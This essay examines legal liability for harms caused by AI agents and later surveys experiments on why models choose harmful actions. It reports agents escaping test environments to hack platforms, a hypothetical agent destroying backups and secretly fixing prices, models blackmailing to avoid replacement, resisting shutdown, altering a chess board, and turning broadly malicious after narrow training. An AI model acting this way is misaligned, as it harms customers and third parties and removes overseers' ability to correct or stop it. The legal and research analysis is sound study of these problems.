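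Quoine argued that its customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known this, a combination that can make a contract void. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the trial judge looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The appeal judges agreed that Boonen's knowledge mattered, but they also considered what he knew from then until the trades took place. Otherwise, a programmer who later discovered that other traders were making mistakes could leave the software running to exploit them, then argue that he hadn't known when he wrote the code.

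The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They upheld the contracts, accepting the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might come about.

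Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening. He believed anyone who saw the trades would recognise them as an error, as shown by B2C2's email to Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He objected that the trial judge's approach would require Boonen either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". In response to similar criticism, the majority said that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake. They also thought it artificial to imagine a human checking trades that both sides had agreed to leave to computers.

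The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so the programmer's choices explain what the program does. Developers' choices explain much less of what an AI agent built on a language model does, because they train it without writing a rule for each action, and it may act differently when given the same task twice. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to such an agent, since it doesn't depend on how the software works. But he proposed it to undo a windfall, and a criminal court could hardly convict people on the basis of what they would have known if they had been watching.

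### What OpenAI knew about a false statement

Five years later, *Walters v OpenAI* (2025) concerned software whose output nobody had programmed in advance. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had defrauded and embezzled from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

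As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", which in American defamation law means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was likely to be (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). The standard does not require hostility. The judge found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, in a passage of the ruling that AEI reproduces. The test therefore concerned what people at OpenAI knew about this particular answer, not what ChatGPT itself might have represented about Walters.

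Walters also failed to prove negligence, because OpenAI had taken reasonable care to reduce false output and had warned users about it. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen such disclaimers. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that steps to reduce false output always rule out actual malice. That seems too generous to developers, since a company can take such steps and still learn that its product is usually wrong about a certain subject. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

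### A distracted driver and a reckless manufacturer

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, Just Security reports, but they charged the backup driver, who had been streaming video, with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence that requires recklessness, and received probation. The case depended on where the driver had been looking, even though the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash.

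In an earlier case, Indiana charged a manufacturer, Ford, with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives knew the design was dangerous and left it unchanged to save money, but the jury acquitted Ford.

In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), a civil jury punished a manufacturer over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver, who had settled separately, bore most of the responsibility.

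According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury could award punitive damages against Tesla only if it found intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct required actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. Gross negligence meant conduct so careless that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety. Since either finding was enough, the award doesn't prove that anyone at Tesla knew a crash was likely. The jury also didn't need to consider what Autopilot "knew", because the claim treated it as a product that Tesla had designed and sold.

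The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief in July opposing the verdict, lists the appeal as pending. If the appeals court throws out the punitive damages, the clearest finding of recklessness against the maker of an automated system will no longer stand.

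### The 2026 hacks and the missing guilty mind

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed other break-ins by models being tested. The obvious criminal law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal statute that forbids knowingly or intentionally accessing a computer without authorization.

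At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, which he said would then read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why this doesn't make OpenAI guilty. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at the companies had told the agents to attack anyone. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

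Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argues that repetition changes this. Only the first company could say that it didn't know its agents might do such a thing, so a further incident would be at least "knowing". The argument is stronger for recklessness than for knowledge. Imagine that a company has learned that one test run in 10,000 ends in a break-in, and it schedules another 50,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is

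1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.993

The company can be practically certain that some run will lead to a break-in, though any given run will almost certainly be harmless. Courts have not usually treated this kind of statistical foresight as knowledge. Car makers can predict roughly how many people will die in their cars next year, but that doesn't make them guilty of murder. The judge in *Walters* likewise asked about one false statement, even though OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes in general.

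Recklessness may be enough under part of the statute. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that is "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". One provision of the Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, so applying it to the 2026 hacks would again raise the question of whose intention counts.

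Officials have not seemed eager to pursue companies whose AI agents hack. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". If that became its policy, even a company that knew its agents would break in somewhere might escape investigation. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported in mid-October that California's attorney general was making inquiries but that nobody had filed criminal charges. The title of Lake (2026), *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*, quotes a security expert who thinks companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks.

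Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would amend the statute. It would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). The standard for operators involves recklessness. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors could convict a developer without proving that anybody there was aware of the danger. The bill may struggle to pass. Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

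### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has already changed its civil law through Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the backup agent's victim sued in California, the storage company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

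Baker Botts call the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes a defence without creating a new ground for liability, so the customer would still have to prove a claim under ordinary law, such as a failure to take reasonable care. The section also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the storage company could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, as long as it didn't use the agent's autonomy itself as an excuse. The law covers only civil actions, so it would not affect a prosecution over the 2026 hacks.

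### A harm that nobody should have foreseen

These cases do not settle what happens when no human intended a harm, foresaw it or should have foreseen it. Suppose the storage company had tested its agent carefully and limited it to temporary files, but the agent had found a way around the limits that no expert had thought possible, tracked down the second copy of the customer's data, and destroyed it to keep the disk free.

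People who think existing law is adequate can point out that the customer probably has a contract. A company that promises to keep data safe can be liable for breaking that promise even if it was careful, unless the contract limits its liability. Each published incident also makes another kind of harm easier to foresee, and a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind, as the majority in *Quoine* said of mistakes. In 2023 the heads of several federal agencies said that "existing legal authorities apply" to AI.

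Product liability might help a victim who has no contract, but its scope is uncertain. American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a unit that departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful. When the design itself is at issue, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks, which raises the original problem of foreseeability again. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would settle this for AI systems by classifying them as products. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive does cover software, but it doesn't compensate for the loss of data used professionally, so it would not help the business whose backups the agent destroyed. It also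 generally excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The commentary on Mondaq argues that there is a gap, at least in criminal law. In its example, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. Months later, the agent starts using false billing codes to overcharge the government. Health care fraud requires somebody to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human did. At worst, the staff were negligent in not noticing, which may support a civil claim but not a conviction for fraud. The commentary adds that even if the law recognised an agent's own intent, it would be hard to prove because the agent's decision-making is opaque.

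The hospital's staff arguably *should* have foreseen the overcharging, so the gap in criminal law is wider than in civil law. Federal law sometimes allows conviction without a guilty mind. The commentary mentions a doctrine that makes corporate officers strictly liable for certain food and drug offences, though only for misdemeanours.

People were harmed without anyone being at fault long before AI, but these cases are unusual because an agent has replaced an employee. A billing clerk who knowingly used false codes could go to prison. An employee who sought out and deleted a customer's last backup to keep a disk clear would have committed a wrong, and the employer might have to pay for it even if the employer had been careful. When an agent does either of these things, there may be no guilty person and no employee's wrong to attribute to the company, although the company gets the same benefit.

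Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that AI developers might resemble the owner of a tiger who "didn't put a lock on the cage". That owner is at fault for leaving the cage unlocked, but under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. If courts applied that rule to AI agents, victims would receive compensation even for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and courts would not need to decide what the agent or its developer had in mind.

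## Legal proposals for judging an AI agent's own conduct

Courts could award victims compensation without asking what an AI agent intended if they treated its developers like the keepers of wild animals. Several legal scholars want courts to look more closely at the agent's conduct, but disagree about whether an agent can have intentions and who should be held responsible for its actions.

Suppose two coffee roasters compete to buy beans from the same growers. One of them licenses a purchasing agent from a software supplier and tells it to protect the company's margins. The agent contacts the other roaster's purchasing agent, and they agree that neither will pay more than $6 a kilo. In its chain of thought, the first agent calls this "ordinary coordination" between buyers. Nobody at either company reads the messages, and the growers lose money.

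The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on prices, whether they are buying or selling. A human purchasing manager who made this deal could go to prison. Thinking it was ordinary coordination wouldn't help the manager, because that is a mistake about the law, though a mistake about the facts might help, such as thinking the other buyer belonged to the same company. But the Act requires an agreement, which courts often describe as a "meeting of the minds", and no human at either roaster agreed to anything.

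### Judging the company's care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents lack human-like intentions. They worry that companies could therefore use AI to escape any law that depends on intent. They propose two remedies. First, courts would presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where the law normally requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

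The two remedies would require the growers to prove different things. Under the presumption, they could rely on the messages, since a common price is the foreseeable result of agreeing on one, and the roaster would be liable for its agent's deal. Under the reasonableness standard, they would have to show that the roaster or the supplier had been careless, perhaps because neither had tested what the agent does when it meets a competitor's agent. Reasonable care might also come to include designing agents to obey human laws, as *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes. The agent's remark about ordinary coordination wouldn't matter under either remedy. Ayres and Balkin don't say when the presumption becomes "necessary", and they rely mainly on reasonable care in their two worked examples, defamation and copyright.

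Critics can object that this erases the moral difference between malice and mistake. An agent that hid its messages from the roaster's compliance staff would get the same treatment as one that misunderstood antitrust law, if the companies had taken the same precautions. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some understanding of the fear the messages would cause, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no such freedom. Human malice would still count, so a roaster that told its agent to fix prices would be responsible for fixing them on purpose.

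The weak point in this answer is that the penalty falls on people at the roaster rather than on the agent, and the threat of liability can deter them from useful things as well as harmful ones. That may be acceptable when the penalty is damages, but imprisoning someone for carelessness under a statute aimed at conspirators is much harder to justify. People at the roaster may not even know what care the law expects. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* lists the need for well-defined standards of care among the main obstacles to convicting people of negligence over AI.

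### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to deny that AI agents can have intentions in any legal sense. They define intent by its function, as a tool that the law uses to allocate responsibility. Their clearest example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. American statutes also let "electronic agents" form contracts that no human has reviewed. If two agents can make a binding contract, it seems natural to say that they can make an illegal one. (Nay runs a company that sells legal tools for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats them.)

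Under this proposal, a court would weigh five factors: how much initiative the system took, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. The coffee agent scores highly on initiative, since nobody suggested contacting the rival. The messages might also show persistence if, for example, the other agent had refused $5.50 and the coffee agent then proposed $6. The court could then treat the agreement as intentional and order the roaster to pay damages. Gervais and Nay would not extend this to criminal guilt. A criminal court would examine whether somebody at the roaster or the supplier had consciously disregarded a serious risk in deploying the agent.

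Gervais and Nay support the proposal with two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server despite faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents held 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence and made up budget limits that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that such results make it harder for companies to claim they had no idea what their agents might do.

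That is a fair use of the experiments, but they are weaker evidence about intent, because the coffee agent would work just as hard to protect margins whether the growers' losses were a means or a side effect.

A more worrying objection is that functional intent could shield the humans, because if the agent intended the deal, a manager can say that the agent was the price-fixer. Gervais and Nay reply that their approach never makes the agent a defendant and instead attributes its conduct to the company, much as the law already does with an employee's. In their view, people find it easier to blame the system's autonomy when courts give its behaviour no legal significance. Their reply is convincing about compensation, because the roaster has to pay, but less convincing about individuals. The manager escapes unless prosecutors can prove awareness of the risk, and a company might find it profitable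 to pay damages now and then.

### Whether legal intent is a state of mind

Gervais and Nay claim that intent in law has never been simply a report of what is in someone's mind. That is true of contracts, but one of the criminal cases they cite is evidence against it. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he had thought they were abandoned. He had taken them on purpose, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider what he believed.

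The Court expected juries to infer intent from the circumstances, but Morissette's belief would have been irrelevant if the law had *defined* intent as a pattern of outward conduct. None of the five factors covers what the agent took the facts to be, so they would be a poor guide to its intent if the coffee agent had wrongly concluded that the other buyer belonged to its own company.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) define an AI's mental states by its dispositions. They define purpose using Bratman's marks of intention. On their account, an AI knows something if it has enough of the dispositions that go with knowing it, such as saying yes when asked whether it is true and changing its plans on learning that it is false.

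A court could use this to examine the mistaken coffee agent. Experts could ask the agent whom it had been dealing with, then run it again with a message stating clearly that the other buyer was a competitor. If it dropped the deal, that would be good evidence that its mistake had mattered, but if it carried on, the supposed mistake would be a poor excuse. Abbott and Sarch accept that such an inquiry could be prohibitively expensive. They also don't say how many dispositions are enough, or what a court should do when an agent gives one answer under questioning and acts on another.

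### Using the agent as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want courts to study the agent to judge the humans behind it. They call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction because it is meant to let a court look past the agent to the people who made and used it, whereas corporate personhood can shield the people inside a company from view. After a harm, the court would examine the goal the agent's designers gave it as a stand-in for intent, what the agent could predict as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved and judge how much each link contributed to the harm.

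In the coffee case, the link between the supplier and the agent would weigh heavily if the supplier had trained the agent to maximise margins without limiting its contact with competitors. The roaster's link to the agent might weigh little, because the roaster's instruction to protect margins was lawful and vague. Much of the liability could therefore move from the roaster, which profited, to the supplier, which sold the software.

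Mukherjee and Chang apply their approach to a real dispute about RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. The US government alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data and adopted its recommendations, and that this kept rents high. In a related private case, a court held that renters had plausibly alleged an unlawful agreement, and dozens of landlords later agreed to settlements of about $142 million. But the landlords, unlike the two roasters, had chosen to share their data and use a common adviser, so a court could find an agreement in those human decisions.

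The approach could also give developers an incentive to prefer models that don't log legal concerns. If the coffee agent had logged a warning that its deal might be illegal, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having known about the risk. The agent wrote "ordinary coordination" instead, which helps the developer. Mukherjee and Chang respond that developers can't plead ignorance of risks described in their training data. But a language model's training data describe almost every crime. If that makes all of those crimes foreseeable, the protection that Mukherjee and Chang promise developers for truly unforeseeable behaviour would cover very little.

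Yavar Bathaee is more pessimistic about the evidence. In his 2018 article *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, he argues that the usual legal tests fail when nobody can tell why a system acted. A court might learn from an agent's training that it was built to protect margins, but not why it chose a cartel. Bathaee would relax the intent requirement when a company lets an opaque system act alone, and keep it when humans supervise the system or can understand it. The growers would therefore need less proof of intent against a roaster that left its agent unsupervised. If a manager had approved each purchase, the court would examine the manager's intent in the usual way.

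One difficulty is that a company might appoint a manager to approve everything unread in order to benefit from the stricter test, though a court could check what the manager read. Another difficulty is that the coffee agent left far more evidence than many older algorithms did, including messages in plain English. Bathaee's argument still holds if those messages and the chain of thought don't reveal the agent's real reasons, but that is a question about models that legal reasoning alone can't settle.

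Gervais and Nay propose counting a system's opacity in favour of treating the agent's conduct as intentional, and letting courts draw adverse inferences when a defendant can't explain its system. But a company's inability to explain its agent isn't evidence that the agent was trying to form a cartel. The rule is better understood as a penalty for deploying systems nobody can explain, and it may well be a sensible one.

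### Putting the agent itself on trial

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, sets out three models of liability. Under the first, if the roaster had deliberately used the agent to fix prices, the roaster would be guilty and the agent its instrument. Under the second, if the roaster or the supplier had no such plan but should have foreseen the price-fixing, they could be liable for negligence. Under the third, the agent itself is guilty if it meets every element of the offence, including the mental ones. Prosecutors would use the messages to show that it had made an agreement and knew it was dealing with a competitor. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy concedes that it may be too early to impose criminal liability on technology, but calls such liability "inevitable" unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

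Convicting the agent would probably achieve little. Gervais and Nay object that it can't be punished, deterred or shamed, and that any cost falls on its owner or developer. Hallevy sees "no substantive legal difference" between an agent and a corporation, which criminal courts already convict although it has no body or feelings. But Shruti Rajagopalan identifies a practical difference in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. When fining a corporation works, it is because the fine affects what those people do. The roaster could shut down a convicted agent and start an identical copy the next morning.

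Abbott and Sarch seriously consider holding AI agents criminally liable for what they call "Hard AI Crimes", where no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They imagine an agent that buys class materials for Harvard students and learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, which kills some of the students, even though everyone involved took reasonable care. A court could deem such an agent culpable if it was able to take account of people's interests and the law but acted as if they mattered less than they do. Abbott and Sarch also suggest that a conviction could express society's condemnation even if software can't suffer and so can't really be punished.

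They nevertheless decide against it. The agent would need some form of legal personality, which might lead to AI systems acquiring rights over time, and they think milder reforms could achieve much the same. They would instead assign each AI a "Responsible Person", who would have legal duties to supervise it and face criminal penalties for neglecting those duties. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. In the coffee case, that points to the software supplier, even though the roaster gained from the deal.

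The Responsible Person could also be strictly liable, meaning guilty even without fault. Abbott and Sarch cite the philosopher Antony Duff's objection that strict criminal liability portrays innocent people as wrongdoers. They also have serious reservations, and prefer to penalise negligent or reckless breaches of duty. But under that approach, a supplier that had fulfilled its duties would be innocent, and the Hard AI Crime that prompted the proposal would still go unpunished. To compensate victims, they suggest broader civil liability or a fund like the American scheme for people injured by vaccines.

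### When the companies were careful

The proposals differ most when nobody was at fault. The table compares two versions of the coffee case. Nobody supervised the agent's individual purchases in either version. In the first, the roaster and the supplier took no precautions. In the second, both took every reasonable precaution, and no expert could have predicted the deal.

| Proposal | Careless companies | Careful companies | Main evidence |
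|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin, reasonable care | Whichever company was careless pays | Nobody is liable | Testing and safeguards |
| Ayres and Balkin, presumed intent | The roaster pays | The roaster probably pays | The messages |
| Gervais and Nay | The roaster pays, and reckless managers may be guilty | The roaster probably still pays | The agent's initiative and persistence |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The companies share liability according to their choices | Nobody is liable | Training goals, logged predictions and safeguards |
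| Bathaee | The roaster is liable on weaker proof of intent | The roaster may still be liable | How opaque and unsupervised the agent was |
| Hallevy, direct liability | The agent is guilty, and negligent people may be too | Only the agent is guilty | The agreement and what the agent knew |
| Abbott and Sarch | The supplier is guilty if it neglected its duties | Nobody is guilty, but a fund may pay the growers | The supplier's supervision |

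For compensation, the strongest case is for making the roaster pay the growers even if it was careful, as it generally would have to if a human purchasing manager had made the deal. Under Ayres and Balkin's reasonable-care standard, a careful roaster would owe the growers nothing, which conflicts with their argument that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with an AI agent.

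## Experiments that test why AI models choose harmful actions

Some of the legal proposals would have courts infer an AI agent's intent from its conduct, but different causes can produce the same conduct. Suppose again that an agent deletes a customer's backups to free disk space, then finds and deletes the second copy. It may have reasoned that the space would stay free only if no copy survived. Training may have given it a malicious character, so that it harms people even when it gains nothing. Its developers may have rewarded it so heavily for finishing tasks that it learned to get past any obstacle. Or the deletion may have been an error that served no goal, and on another run the agent would have done something else.

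Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by changing the situation, because each one makes different predictions.

| Explanation | When the harm is no longer useful | When no score is at stake | On unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | The harm stops | The harm continues | Harm appears only where it serves the goal |
| Malicious character | The harm continues | The harm continues | Harm appears there too |
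| Rewarded persistence | The harm stops | The harm becomes rarer | Harm appears where it would raise a score |
| Incoherent error | Errors continue in no consistent direction | No consistent change | Different errors appear |

Both explanations may be true of the same deletion, because rewarded persistence explains where a disposition came from and instrumental reasoning explains how an agent selects an action.

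### Blackmail as a means to an end

The best-known test of instrumental reasoning is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. A language model played an assistant that could read a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model could threaten to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. According to widely quoted figures, five models that were leading at the time but are now old each resorted to blackmail in between 79% and 96% of trials.

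High blackmail rates are consistent with instrumental reasoning, since a model can't pursue its goal after being replaced. But Lynch and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, even though it no longer protected any of the company's goals. Some wrote that they didn't trust the assurance that the new model would have the same priorities, and others that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

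The researchers also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 stated that the scenario was real with runs in which it stated that it was a test. The usually quoted figures are that it blackmailed in about 55% of the former and 6.5% of the latter. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. It is weaker evidence that believing the scenario caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not control which statement the model made in each run. A model that recognizes a test may also behave well because it expects to be watched.

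### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it, and Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange.

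*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that research on AI "scheming" is repeating these mistakes. Scheming means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. According to the paper, many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires.

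One example from Summerfield and colleagues is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. Another example is a study of models cheating at chess, which defined cheating to include unexpected moves, so a model that simply played badly could be counted as cheating. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to alter the board in 74% of games.

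They also think the cover story is often much of the reason a result seems alarming. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it another is better, and it wavers between the two. Nobody would be alarmed. But if the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, people take the same wavering as evidence that AI resists human control.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize the blackmail study because its scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't predict how they behave at home.

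Summerfield and colleagues argue that a single alarming case is not enough, even when the possible harm is catastrophic. When a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, for example, only repeated observation can show whether the player is a cheat or made a mistake. The researchers find it suggestive that models' written reasoning appears to show scheming, but point out that this reasoning may reflect only part of what determines the output. They concede that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, so it can be right to publish some findings before running every control.

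Critics can also reply that scheming matters even when it is part of following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues respond that a model that only follows instructions is considerably less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. This answer is less convincing, because nobody told the backup agent to destroy the second copy. It chose that means of carrying out an ordinary instruction. The comparison with actors is weak for a similar reason. An actor's stage gun fires blanks, but an agent's tools may be connected to real systems, in which case the customer's data is lost whatever role the model is playing.

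The demand for controls is harder to dismiss, because to learn why a model did something harmful, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the harm goes away.

### Clearer instructions about shutdown

In the original experiments on shutdown resistance, by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, models had to finish a set of maths problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that this conflict caused the resistance. When they retested the models in 2025 with clearer instructions, the resistance disappeared.

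When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance that it must allow a shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. They counted any other action, even a brief delay, as a failure. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they also told the model that a newer one would replace it, although a model with a drive to survive should have resisted. Two OpenAI models also complied in every run with the clearer instructions. When the shutdown came after the maths problems, all three models complied every time, even with the original wording.

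Gemini's written reasoning supported this interpretation. In many of the runs where it failed to comply, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it was meant to solve.

These results can be explained without a survival drive, but they fit instrumental reasoning quite well. The models resisted shutdown only when it would get in the way of the task. Critics of the retest made this point, arguing that an explicit instruction had merely outweighed the model's reason to keep running, and that the same reason would arise in other situations where nobody had thought to write an instruction. Nanda replied that a goal assigned by a user differs in an important way from one that a model carries from task to task, because the user can attach limits to an assigned goal.

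The disagreement is about whether people can write adequate limits in advance. A general rule such as "do nothing your creators would object to" might be enough for a model that understands it and gives it priority. But a rule about shutdown would not have protected the customer's second copy.

Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions developers normally use to set the rules. A wish to survive would not obviously depend on which part of the prompt contained the instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their set-up and found it less effective than their own. An observer who learns only that a model "ignored an order to shut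 down" therefore knows very little about why it did so.

### A malicious character from narrow training

Instrumental reasoning can't easily explain a model that recommends harm when it has nothing to gain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported such models in 2025 and describe them in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also answered harmless questions by praising Nazi ideology, offering dangerous advice or stating that AI should enslave humans.

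On a selected set of questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, because researchers use "emergent" for unexpected behaviours that appear only in sufficiently large or capable language models.

The insecure-code experiments included the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues want, and their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, praises the work for this. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, so broad misalignment is different from a willingness to help bad people. In the most revealing control, the insecure code was identical but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and broad misalignment did not appear.

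So the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The examples differed in whether the assistant seemed to be slipping flaws into the work of somebody who trusted it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent a model perceives behind the assistant's answers determines what it learns from them. A person reading the same examples might likewise conclude that the assistant was malicious, and expect it to behave badly elsewhere.

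This explanation doesn't cover every case. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that they had told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and GPT-4o again gave misaligned answers to other questions. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a stricter version, in which the researchers removed 34 such numbers. Training on the remaining data could still make a model misaligned. A reader would see no malicious intent in those sequences, so the model must have acquired the trait in some other way.

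Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate of misalignment in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had not been trained to be an assistant, so it does not depend on that training.

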